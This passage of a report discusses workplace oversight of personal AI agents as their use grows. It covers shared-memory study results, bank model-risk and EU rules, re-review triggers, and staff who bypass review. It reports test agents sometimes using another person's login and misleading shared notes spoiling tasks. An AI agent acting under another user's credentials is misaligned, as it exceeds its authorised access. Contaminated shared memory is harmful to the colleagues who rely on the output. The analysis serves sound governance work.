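Sharing produced modest gains, and the tests favoured it in some respects. In the website tests, the researchers excluded a user's own experience of the site being tested from her private memory. In the errand tests, the system learned only from tasks that a grader had marked as fully successful, and an office usually has no such grader. Sharing helped most when users had little relevant experience of their own, so a new colleague might benefit more than the person who bought the agent.

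A rough calculation shows when the benefits of sharing could outweigh the damage. Suppose an agent succeeds at 43% of its tasks with private memory and 47% with shared lessons, roughly the rates Hu and colleagues found for one model's steps on websites. Suppose also that a misleading note spoils 60% of the otherwise successful tasks in which the agent retrieves it. The gain would disappear if the agent retrieved such a note in about 14% of tasks. If cleaning the notes cut that 60% to 6%, close to the result for Slack, the agent would still do better with shared lessons even if it retrieved a misleading note in every task. This calculation combines results from different tests and assumes that a silent wrong answer is no worse than a failed task.

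A pool of lessons might also help with copying. If the purchaser's colleagues had separate agents that read the same pool, her correction about credit notes could reach their agents without anyone having to find the copies, though a mistake could spread the same way.

### How many users, and how many runs

Three of the studies report results for different numbers of users, and all three found that larger groups were harder for the agents. In Muses-Bench's meetings of 2 to 20 participants, success fell and conversations became longer as groups grew. *μ-Bench* found that group size was the most consistent source of difficulty across 13 voice systems.

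*Org-Agent* (2026) measures the decline for GPT-4o mini used directly and for a version designed for organisations. On Muses-Bench's meeting task, each additional user lowered the ordinary version's score by 4.58 points and the redesigned version's by 1.67, so five more users would lower them by about 23 and 8 points. The losses were smaller for tasks that involved choosing or carrying out instructions. Newer models may lose less, and a straight line fitted to one old model is weak evidence about groups larger than those tested.

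The other experiments do not answer this question. So and colleagues used 99 people throughout, while Yang, Li and colleagues paired one earlier request with one later task at a time. None of these studies starts with a personal agent and adds colleagues as its memory builds up, the change an employer would want to understand. They also focus on people who use the agent directly, so they provide little evidence about colleagues who only read its output.

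Simulated users affect the results too. When Yang, Zhu and colleagues had a weaker model play the people in the meetings, the same agents' success fell by 3 to 28 points. Human raters scored the plausibility of a sample of 60 Muses-Bench cases at an average of 4.18 out of 5, but real colleagues also know each other and can ask each other questions in person. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how many meetings an office agent would get wrong.

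Many of the samples are small. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists 562 conversations for MuPPET and 85 scenarios for another test, with four to ten users in each. A small sample can show a difference as large as 31 runs against none, but it cannot show that a rare failure never happens. If researchers see no failures in n independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level.

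DeepSeek's 0 out of 60 with ordinary notes is therefore compatible with a rate of 5%. At that rate, if the purchaser's twelve colleagues made 240 runs a week, the agent would use somebody else's login 12 times. In So and colleagues' follow-up tests, agents never made this mistake in 720 runs when the notes named the login's owner. By the same rule, the rate could be up to 0.4%, or one mistake a week in that office. The uncertainty is greater than this suggests, because the 720 runs repeated the same few dozen tasks.

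## What could reopen an approval when use grows

When colleagues start to use an employee's personal AI agent, the employer has to decide at what point it needs closer supervision. Regulators sometimes have to make the same decision about other things that start small. British supervisors expect banks to re-rate the models they rely on. US federal agencies can run small AI pilots under lighter rules, and the European Union gives online platforms extra duties once they reach 45 million users. None of these rules covers an employee's invoice agent, but each depends on a measurement that somebody can collect and a person who has to act on it, and an employer's own rule would need both.

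### How British banks re-rate their models

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* in 2023. Since 17 May 2024, the principles have applied to UK banks that use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Under the principles, a model applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into a result, such as an estimate of how many borrowers will default.

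The authority expects each bank to list its models and rate them for materiality (how much depends on them) and complexity. A model that applies to more customers can get a higher materiality rating, and more frequent or extensive use can raise its complexity rating. The combined rating determines how thoroughly and how often independent validators check the model.

Three of the principles would be useful for personal agents:

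- The bank's inventory compares each model's intended use with its actual use.
- Routine monitoring covers whether anyone has used a model beyond its intended use, and whether the results were acceptable.
- Validators who recheck a model also reassess its rating, including the information behind it.

The comparison for the purchaser's invoice agent would take one line. The agent was intended for one buyer, but 13 now use it and finance relies on the entries.

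Banks recheck low-rated models less often, and validators reassess the rating during the recheck, so a model can keep a low rating after its use has grown. If a bank rechecks its lowest-rated models every three years, and one of them goes from 500 customers to 50,000 in its first year, that model could keep its low rating for two more years. The authority reduces this risk by expecting banks to set how often they reassess ratings, and by making each model's owner accountable for getting its rating right. But the owner then has to notice the growth and report it, even though a higher rating will probably bring her more work.

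In October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority told banks that it had looked at their AI models and found that some banks' inventories contradicted their own policies (*Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable*, 2025). For example, a policy might set medium complexity as the minimum for AI models while the inventory listed them as low.

The supervisors also warned that a bank can underestimate the risk if it uses the same AI technique in several portfolios or countries and rates each use separately. An employer can underestimate the risk of copied agents in the same way. It could reasonably rate each of twelve copies of the invoice agent as minor, although they might all enter credit notes as charges.

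The supervisors suggested that banks set measurable triggers for revalidating a model, but they had falling performance in mind. An agent can gain twelve users without performing any worse for its maker.

The British rules still apply and have since widened. According to Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, the authority decided in April 2026 to assess banks' stress-testing models against the same principles.

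### The new US guidance leaves out AI agents

US supervisors issued their main guidance on bank models, known as SR 11-7, in April 2011, nine months before JPMorgan approved its spreadsheet risk model. They replaced it on April 17, 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* lets a bank treat a model as immaterial if little depends on it. The bank then need only identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that could make it material. A manager could similarly approve an agent for personal use with little scrutiny but write down what would reopen the approval, such as a second user or a department that relies on the output.

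The guidance also recommends considering further analysis and reviewing existing controls when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. But supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring the guidance, and they expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance does not cover simple spreadsheet arithmetic, generative AI or AI agents. It would probably cover JPMorgan's Excel model, because that model used statistical theory to estimate losses, but it would not cover the purchaser's agent.

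In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced that supervisors would soon ask for information about how banks use AI, including agents. The OCC has since given its bank examiners a separate framework for AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the term in an October 2026 executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. Its example is a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents.

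Under that approach, an employer would review the invoice agent again when finance began to base its cash forecast on the entries, even though the agent had no new users. This kind of change is hard to detect because software can count an agent's users, but somebody has to ask finance what it does with the entries.

### Pilots with a limited scale and duration

US federal agencies must apply safeguards when AI output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. These include testing the system before use, assessing its likely effects and monitoring it afterwards. An agency that does not comply must stop using the AI.

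A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration. The agency's chief AI officer must certify that the pilot may go ahead, and the agency must track these certifications centrally. Where possible, the agency must let people who may interact with the AI opt out, and it must still apply the safeguards where practicable.

The exemption sets no maximum number of users or days. That leaves room for different kinds of pilot, but somebody has to decide when a pilot has become normal use. Agencies also have to list their AI uses every year, and *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires them to mark each use as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. Anyone who compared the lists could spot a use marked as a pilot three years in a row.

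Agencies can also waive a safeguard for a particular system, and the rules for waivers are firmer. The chief AI officer must certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and must reassess it sooner if the conditions or context of use change significantly. The yearly certification can catch changes that nobody noticed when they happened.

An employer could put similar limits on a personal-use approval, such as "one user, until June 30". Anybody could check both limits, whereas an approval "for personal productivity" gives a reviewer nothing specific to check.

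### Counting users and judging purpose in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act gives online platforms and search engines extra duties when they average at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Platforms must publish their average user numbers for the previous six months at least every six months. The European Commission designates those that reach the threshold, and they have four months to comply. A platform loses the designation only after a full year below the threshold.

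The averaging would also suit an agent with few regular users. If the purchaser demonstrated hers to 40 colleagues at a training day and only two used it again, a count on that day would make it look widely used, but an average over four weeks would not.

Even a precise threshold can lead to disputes over who counts as a user. The online fashion retailer Zalando argued that only about 30 million of its customers should count, because it sells its own goods as well as those of other sellers. In September 2025 the EU's General Court accepted a figure of more than 83 million, since Zalando could not identify which customers had seen the other sellers' information. An employer has to decide who counts as a user before it sets a limit. If the purchaser shares her agent with a group of 400 and twelve of them use it, the audience could be 13 people if only actual users count, or 401 if everyone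 with access does.

A platform's user count brings it under supervision, but later reviews do not depend on further growth. Once designated, the platform must assess its risks at least once a year and before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

The rules in the EU's AI Act depend mainly on what a system is for. Software intended to filter job applications is generally high-risk even if only one recruiter uses it, while an agent that books meeting rooms for 10,000 people normally is not. Scale matters in a few places. For example, reaching 10,000 registered business users in the EU is one sign that a general-purpose AI model may pose a systemic risk. The Act also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal activities outside work, which would not cover the purchaser's agent.

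An organisation that changes an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk can take on the duties of its provider. Suppose a colleague in human resources copies the invoice agent's instructions and adapts them to rank job applicants. This would be a serious change under a rule based on purpose, even though it would add only one personal agent with one user to a user count. The same rule would never reopen the original agent's approval as it grew from one user to 13, because its purpose would still be entering invoices.

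### Eight possible triggers for an agent

A trigger is an event or measurement that starts a re-review. The table compares eight triggers that an employer could use. The routes are sharing, copying and dependence, the three ways an audience can grow.

| Trigger | Route it can catch | Data the employer needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker gives somebody else access | Sharing, from the first colleague | A log of changes to access | Misses new members of a group that already has access |
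| The number of users passes a limit | Sharing on a larger scale | The number of people with access or in regular use, including group members | Misses a small audience that can reach sensitive data |
| The number of runs passes a limit | Heavy use, by one person or many | A log of runs | Confuses a busy maker with a large audience |
| People outside the team read the output | Dependence | Email recipients and viewers of files | Misses figures that someone forwards or retypes |
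| The agent gains a tool or data source | None directly, but each user may be able to do more | The settings at approval and the settings now | Misses wider access that the maker gets through a promotion |
| The maker leaves or changes jobs | Dependence on one person | Personnel records linked to a list of agents | Comes after the person who understood the agent has gone |
| The approval expires | All three, if the renewal form asks about them | A date and somebody to contact | Can come months late, and makers may renew without thinking |
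| Something stops when the agent is off | Dependence, including unknown readers | A planned pause and a way to report problems | Misses rare uses and may disrupt work |

Consultants already recommend some of these triggers. PwC's *AI agents as workforce counterparts* (2026) advises employers to review agents at set dates and after events such as role changes, system changes, model updates, new regulations or a material shift in performance. Its examples don't include an increase in the number of users. An employer that followed the list could review the invoice agent after every model update without ever checking who uses it.

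### Why the first colleague matters more than the twentieth

In the earlier example, the purchaser misses an average of 0.04 errors a week, and each colleague who runs her agent adds another 0.2. The first colleague raises the total from 0.04 to 0.24, six times as many. The twentieth raises it from 3.84 to 4.04, or about 5%.

Each colleague adds the same number of errors, so total damage still grows with the number of users. But the approver assumed the user would know the invoices, and a limit of 20 users lets up to 19 people who don't know them use the agent before anyone reviews the approval.

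Most agents that a few colleagues share never spread much further, so a full review when the first colleague starts using one would often be unnecessary. An employer could ask a few questions at that point and look more closely when the agent has ten regular users. Agents that can approve payments or open confidential files would get the closer look as soon as the first colleague uses them.

### The delay that comes with an expiry date

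An expiry date needs no log of users, which makes it the simplest trigger for an agent that the employer cannot monitor, such as OpenClaw on a laptop. The delay depends on how long the approval lasts. If the audience is equally likely to grow at any time during a period of T weeks, the average wait until the next review is T/2 weeks. With U unnoticed errors a week after the growth, the expected number before the review is:

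U × T / 2

With the twelve colleagues, U is 2.44. A 26-week approval would allow about 32 unnoticed errors on average before anyone looked at the agent again. A 13-week approval would allow about 16 but require twice as many renewals.

PwC recommends giving each agent its own login that expires, so that old permissions do not outlast an employee's change of job. People can ignore a date on a form, but an agent stops working when its login expires. This affects everyone who depends on the agent, so the employer would need to warn its maker and at least one other person beforehand.

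If the renewal form asks only whether the purchaser still needs her agent, she can truthfully say yes every six months while its audience grows. The form could also ask who else ran the agent last month, who receives its results, and whether she has given anyone a copy. She may not know all the answers, but she would at least have to consider who else the agent affects.

### What a pause can reveal

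Managers at Central Queensland University discovered how much staff relied on Webfuse by shutting part of it down. An employer could test reliance on an agent more cautiously by announcing a short pause and asking people to report what stops.

A short pause can easily miss occasional uses. A pause on one randomly chosen working day has a one in five chance of falling on the day finance prepares its weekly forecast. For a monthly report, the chance is about one in 21. A pause may also go unnoticed because the purchaser enters the invoices by hand, or because finance uses last week's figures without realising they are old.

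It would be safer to let the invoice agent keep entering invoices but delay its output to other departments, with a note saying who to contact. That would show who was waiting for the figures without leaving bills unpaid. Where even a brief delay could cause harm, a reviewer can instead ask the recipients what they would do without the output. They may overestimate how well they would manage, but asking doesn't risk a missed payment.

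### One year in the life of the invoice agent

Suppose an employer gave the purchaser's agent a six-month approval with all of these triggers except the pause. The limits on users and runs come from Microsoft's old Power Platform defaults, so the user trigger is more than 20 named users or any group, and the run trigger is more than 50 launches. The table shows what happens to the agent over an invented year.

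| Week | What happens | Trigger that responds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The purchaser, still the only user, passes 50 launches | Number of runs |
| 10 | Finance starts to base its forecast on the entries | Readers of the output, if finance opens a file that logs its viewers |
| 15 | She shares the agent with twelve colleagues by name | Change in access |
| 20 | The laboratory buyer copies the instructions into his own agent | None |
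| 26 | Nothing changes | Expiry date |
| 30 | She connects the agent to the contracts database | New data source |
| 45 | She moves to another company | Maker's departure |

The run limit triggers a review when there is nothing new to find, while the 13 named users in week 15 are still below the 20-user limit.

If all twelve colleagues had made private copies instead, the run limit might eventually have flagged the busy copies, but as separate requests with nothing to connect them to the purchaser. Copies in another company's software, such as a personal ChatGPT account, would not have appeared.

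### Looking for copies

None of the eight triggers reliably responds to copying, so an employer would need to look for copies separately. It could compare the instructions of every pair of agents in its inventory and flag those that are nearly identical. For 1,000 agents, that is 499,500 pairs, which is little work for a computer.

The comparison would sometimes be misleading. Two buyers who start from the same company template will have similar agents even though neither copied the other. A colleague who rewrites a buyer's instructions in his own words may keep the buyer's mistake without producing a match. The results are more useful as a list of people to tell about a correction than as proof of who copied whom.

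Once an employer finds a group of copies, it could rate them together, as the Prudential Regulation Authority suggested for repeated AI techniques. Thirteen agents that each make 20 runs a week would then count as one tool with 260 runs a week, all exposed to the same faults.

### What people will let colleagues see

Employers also depend on staff being willing to reveal how they use AI. *InquiryBits* (Morris and Maes, 2026) tested this willingness with a prototype built at the MIT Media Lab. The software is for private chats with AI, not agents, but it could help colleagues discover that they are separately solving the same problem.

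In the prototype, the user chooses which chats to include and which colleagues the software may match her with. The software extracts topics from those chats and looks for overlap without showing the chats to anyone. When it finds a match, it asks both people whether to share a short summary and their contact details, and shares them only if both agree. Users can also let their AI systems exchange more background without another person reading it.

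Morris and Maes recruited 80 professionals who used AI chat tools for work at least once a week. Each imported a real work conversation, and the prototype simulated a match with a colleague. The participants then rated how comfortable they would be sharing summaries with different audiences.

| Audience | Average comfort | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Close collaborators | 5.97 | |
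| Immediate team | 5.45 | −0.52 |
| Department | 3.80 | −1.65 |
| Whole company | 2.65 | −1.15 |

Agreement to share fell most between the team and the department. Participants agreed to share about as often when the prototype showed a topic and a summary as when it showed only a topic. For a real system, 48% preferred the version with a summary, 18% preferred the topic alone, and 33% wanted to choose each time.

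This suggests that a company-wide register of personal agents, open to every employee, would require the kind of visibility people like least. Each team could instead keep its own list, and the team leader could report an agent to the IT department when someone outside the team starts to use it. Makers already understand the team boundary, so it would work as a trigger. But an agent shared within a team can still expose confidential contracts.

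Participants' comfort with sharing does not show how risky it is, and they faced no real colleagues. They agreed to share in 92.5% of cases, which Morris and Maes attribute mostly to curiosity about the prototype. When asked, 32% said they would use such a system, and another 47% said they would with conditions, such as control over who sees what. Participants were also regular AI users, who may be more relaxed about sharing than other staff.

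Some of the reluctance had little to do with company rules. One participant worried about feeling "like a fraud" for needing help with something others might expect her to know. Another did not want a colleague's AI to remember a sloppy early draft. An employee might therefore hide an agent that breaks no rule, and she would have another reason to hide it if the review looked like an assessment of her competence.

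A reviewer usually doesn't need to see private conversations with the agent. Wong argues in *Workplace AI has a visibility problem* that reviewers need enough context to judge the reasoning and challenge the result, but rarely need every exploratory prompt. For the invoice agent, that could mean its instructions, its data sources and the mistakes the purchaser usually corrects, but not her chat history.

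### Staff who avoid the review

The most serious objection to re-review is that it may push people towards tools the employer cannot see. PwC warns that employees may create unapproved agents to bypass oversight. In Okta's survey, more than half of the workers who used unapproved AI had found the approval process too slow or difficult.

A trigger based on sharing can make this worse. If adding a colleague starts a review but emailing him the instructions does not, the purchaser has a reason to email the instructions instead. The employer would then have thirteen agents to correct separately rather than one shared agent it could check. It might also report progress, because the number of widely shared agents would have fallen.

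Employers can make the official route the easier one. They can give a shared agent technical support and a second owner, and keep it working when the purchaser is on holiday, none of which she gets from a copied prompt. A short review also gives people less reason to avoid it. Neither better support nor a shorter review will persuade somebody who knows that the agent breaks a rule, so employers still need access checks on the data. If the contracts database blocks the junior colleague, he can't get in through a shared agent, a copy or a browser.

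Promising not to punish people who report an agent may help too, but the employer has to keep that promise the first time a report reveals a problem. If the employer deletes the first useful agent that somebody reports, colleagues will hear about it and may not report their own.

### More reviews than reviewers

Triggers that fire often can create more work than reviewers can finish. As a rough guide, 24% of the scripts that IBM employees shared had at least two users, and 5% had at least six. If 1,000 agents spread in the same way and each review took half an hour, a trigger at the second user would lead to about 240 reviews, or 120 hours of work, and a trigger at the sixth user would lead to about 50 reviews, or 25 hours.

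A small shortage of reviewers can soon cause long delays. If ten agents a week need a review and the reviewers can handle eight, 104 agents will be waiting after a year. A maker who joins the queue then will wait 13 weeks, and will probably find a way around the review in the meantime.

A lighter first review can prevent this. Suppose each of the 240 makers answers a few questions that take a reviewer five minutes to read, and one in five then needs the half-hour review. The reviewers would spend 20 hours on the answers and 24 on the full reviews, a total of 44 hours instead of the 120 needed to give every maker a full review.

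British bank supervisors accept a similar economy. The Prudential Regulation Authority notes that later checks of a model are typically less detailed than the first validation, and that their frequency should match the model's rating. But a bank has a detailed first validation to build on. Most personal agents have never had one, so their "re-review" may be the first real review. The questions should therefore cover what the approver never asked:

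- Whose login does the agent use when somebody else runs it?
- What does the maker check herself that the instructions do not mention?
- What is the worst thing the agent could do if it misread a document?
- Who could run or repair it tomorrow if she were away?

Short reviews can turn into a formality. JPMorgan's reviewers identified the problems with the bank's risk model and still approved it without setting dates for fixing them. An employer could guard against this by giving a few randomly chosen agents a full review after they pass the short one. If the people doing full reviews keep finding, for example, that agents use their makers' logins, either the question on the short form is wrong or nobody is reading the answers.

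Expiry dates create a different kind of queue because they apply to every agent. Renewing 1,000 approvals every six months, at half an hour each, would take 1,000 hours a year. An employer could renew an approval automatically if the maker reports no change and the logs are consistent with that. But the logs would not show copies of the agent or people who only read its output, so random checks would be useful for these agents too.

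### Useful tools that stay private

A purchaser who expects an unpleasant review may decide not to share an agent that would save others time. Suppose it would save each of her twelve colleagues half an hour a week. If a review delays sharing for three weeks, they lose 18 hours, while the reviewer spends half an hour.

These losses are easy to overlook because nobody complains about an agent they never heard of, while a mistaken payment leads to an investigation. Reviewers who are blamed only for mistakes will tend to be too strict, so it would be fairer to judge them partly on how quickly they decide.

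Some evidence suggests that companies can work under this kind of supervision. At meetings summarised by the Bank of England (2026), British banks and insurers said the authority's approach left them enough space to innovate within clear limits. But companies may be polite when they speak to their own regulator, and banks have specialist staff for checking models. Arm is closer to an ordinary office, and it had 22% more Power Platform makers a year after it began to track their apps.

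An employer can also let sharing begin before the review is complete. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before its validation is finished, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely until then. Federal pilots also get lighter rules because their scale and duration are limited. A provisional approval could let up to five colleagues use a personal agent for 30 days. If nobody had reviewed the agent by then, it would go back to one user.

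The provisional approval should not extend to agents that use the maker's login to open restricted data or can make payments without a person's consent, because they could cause serious harm on the first day. The purchaser's agent writes to the accounts system, so her colleagues could start with a version that only drafts the entries. They would each check their drafts against the invoices before submitting them under their own names. Their corrections during those 30 days would also give the reviewer an error rate for people other than the maker, which no approval form contains.
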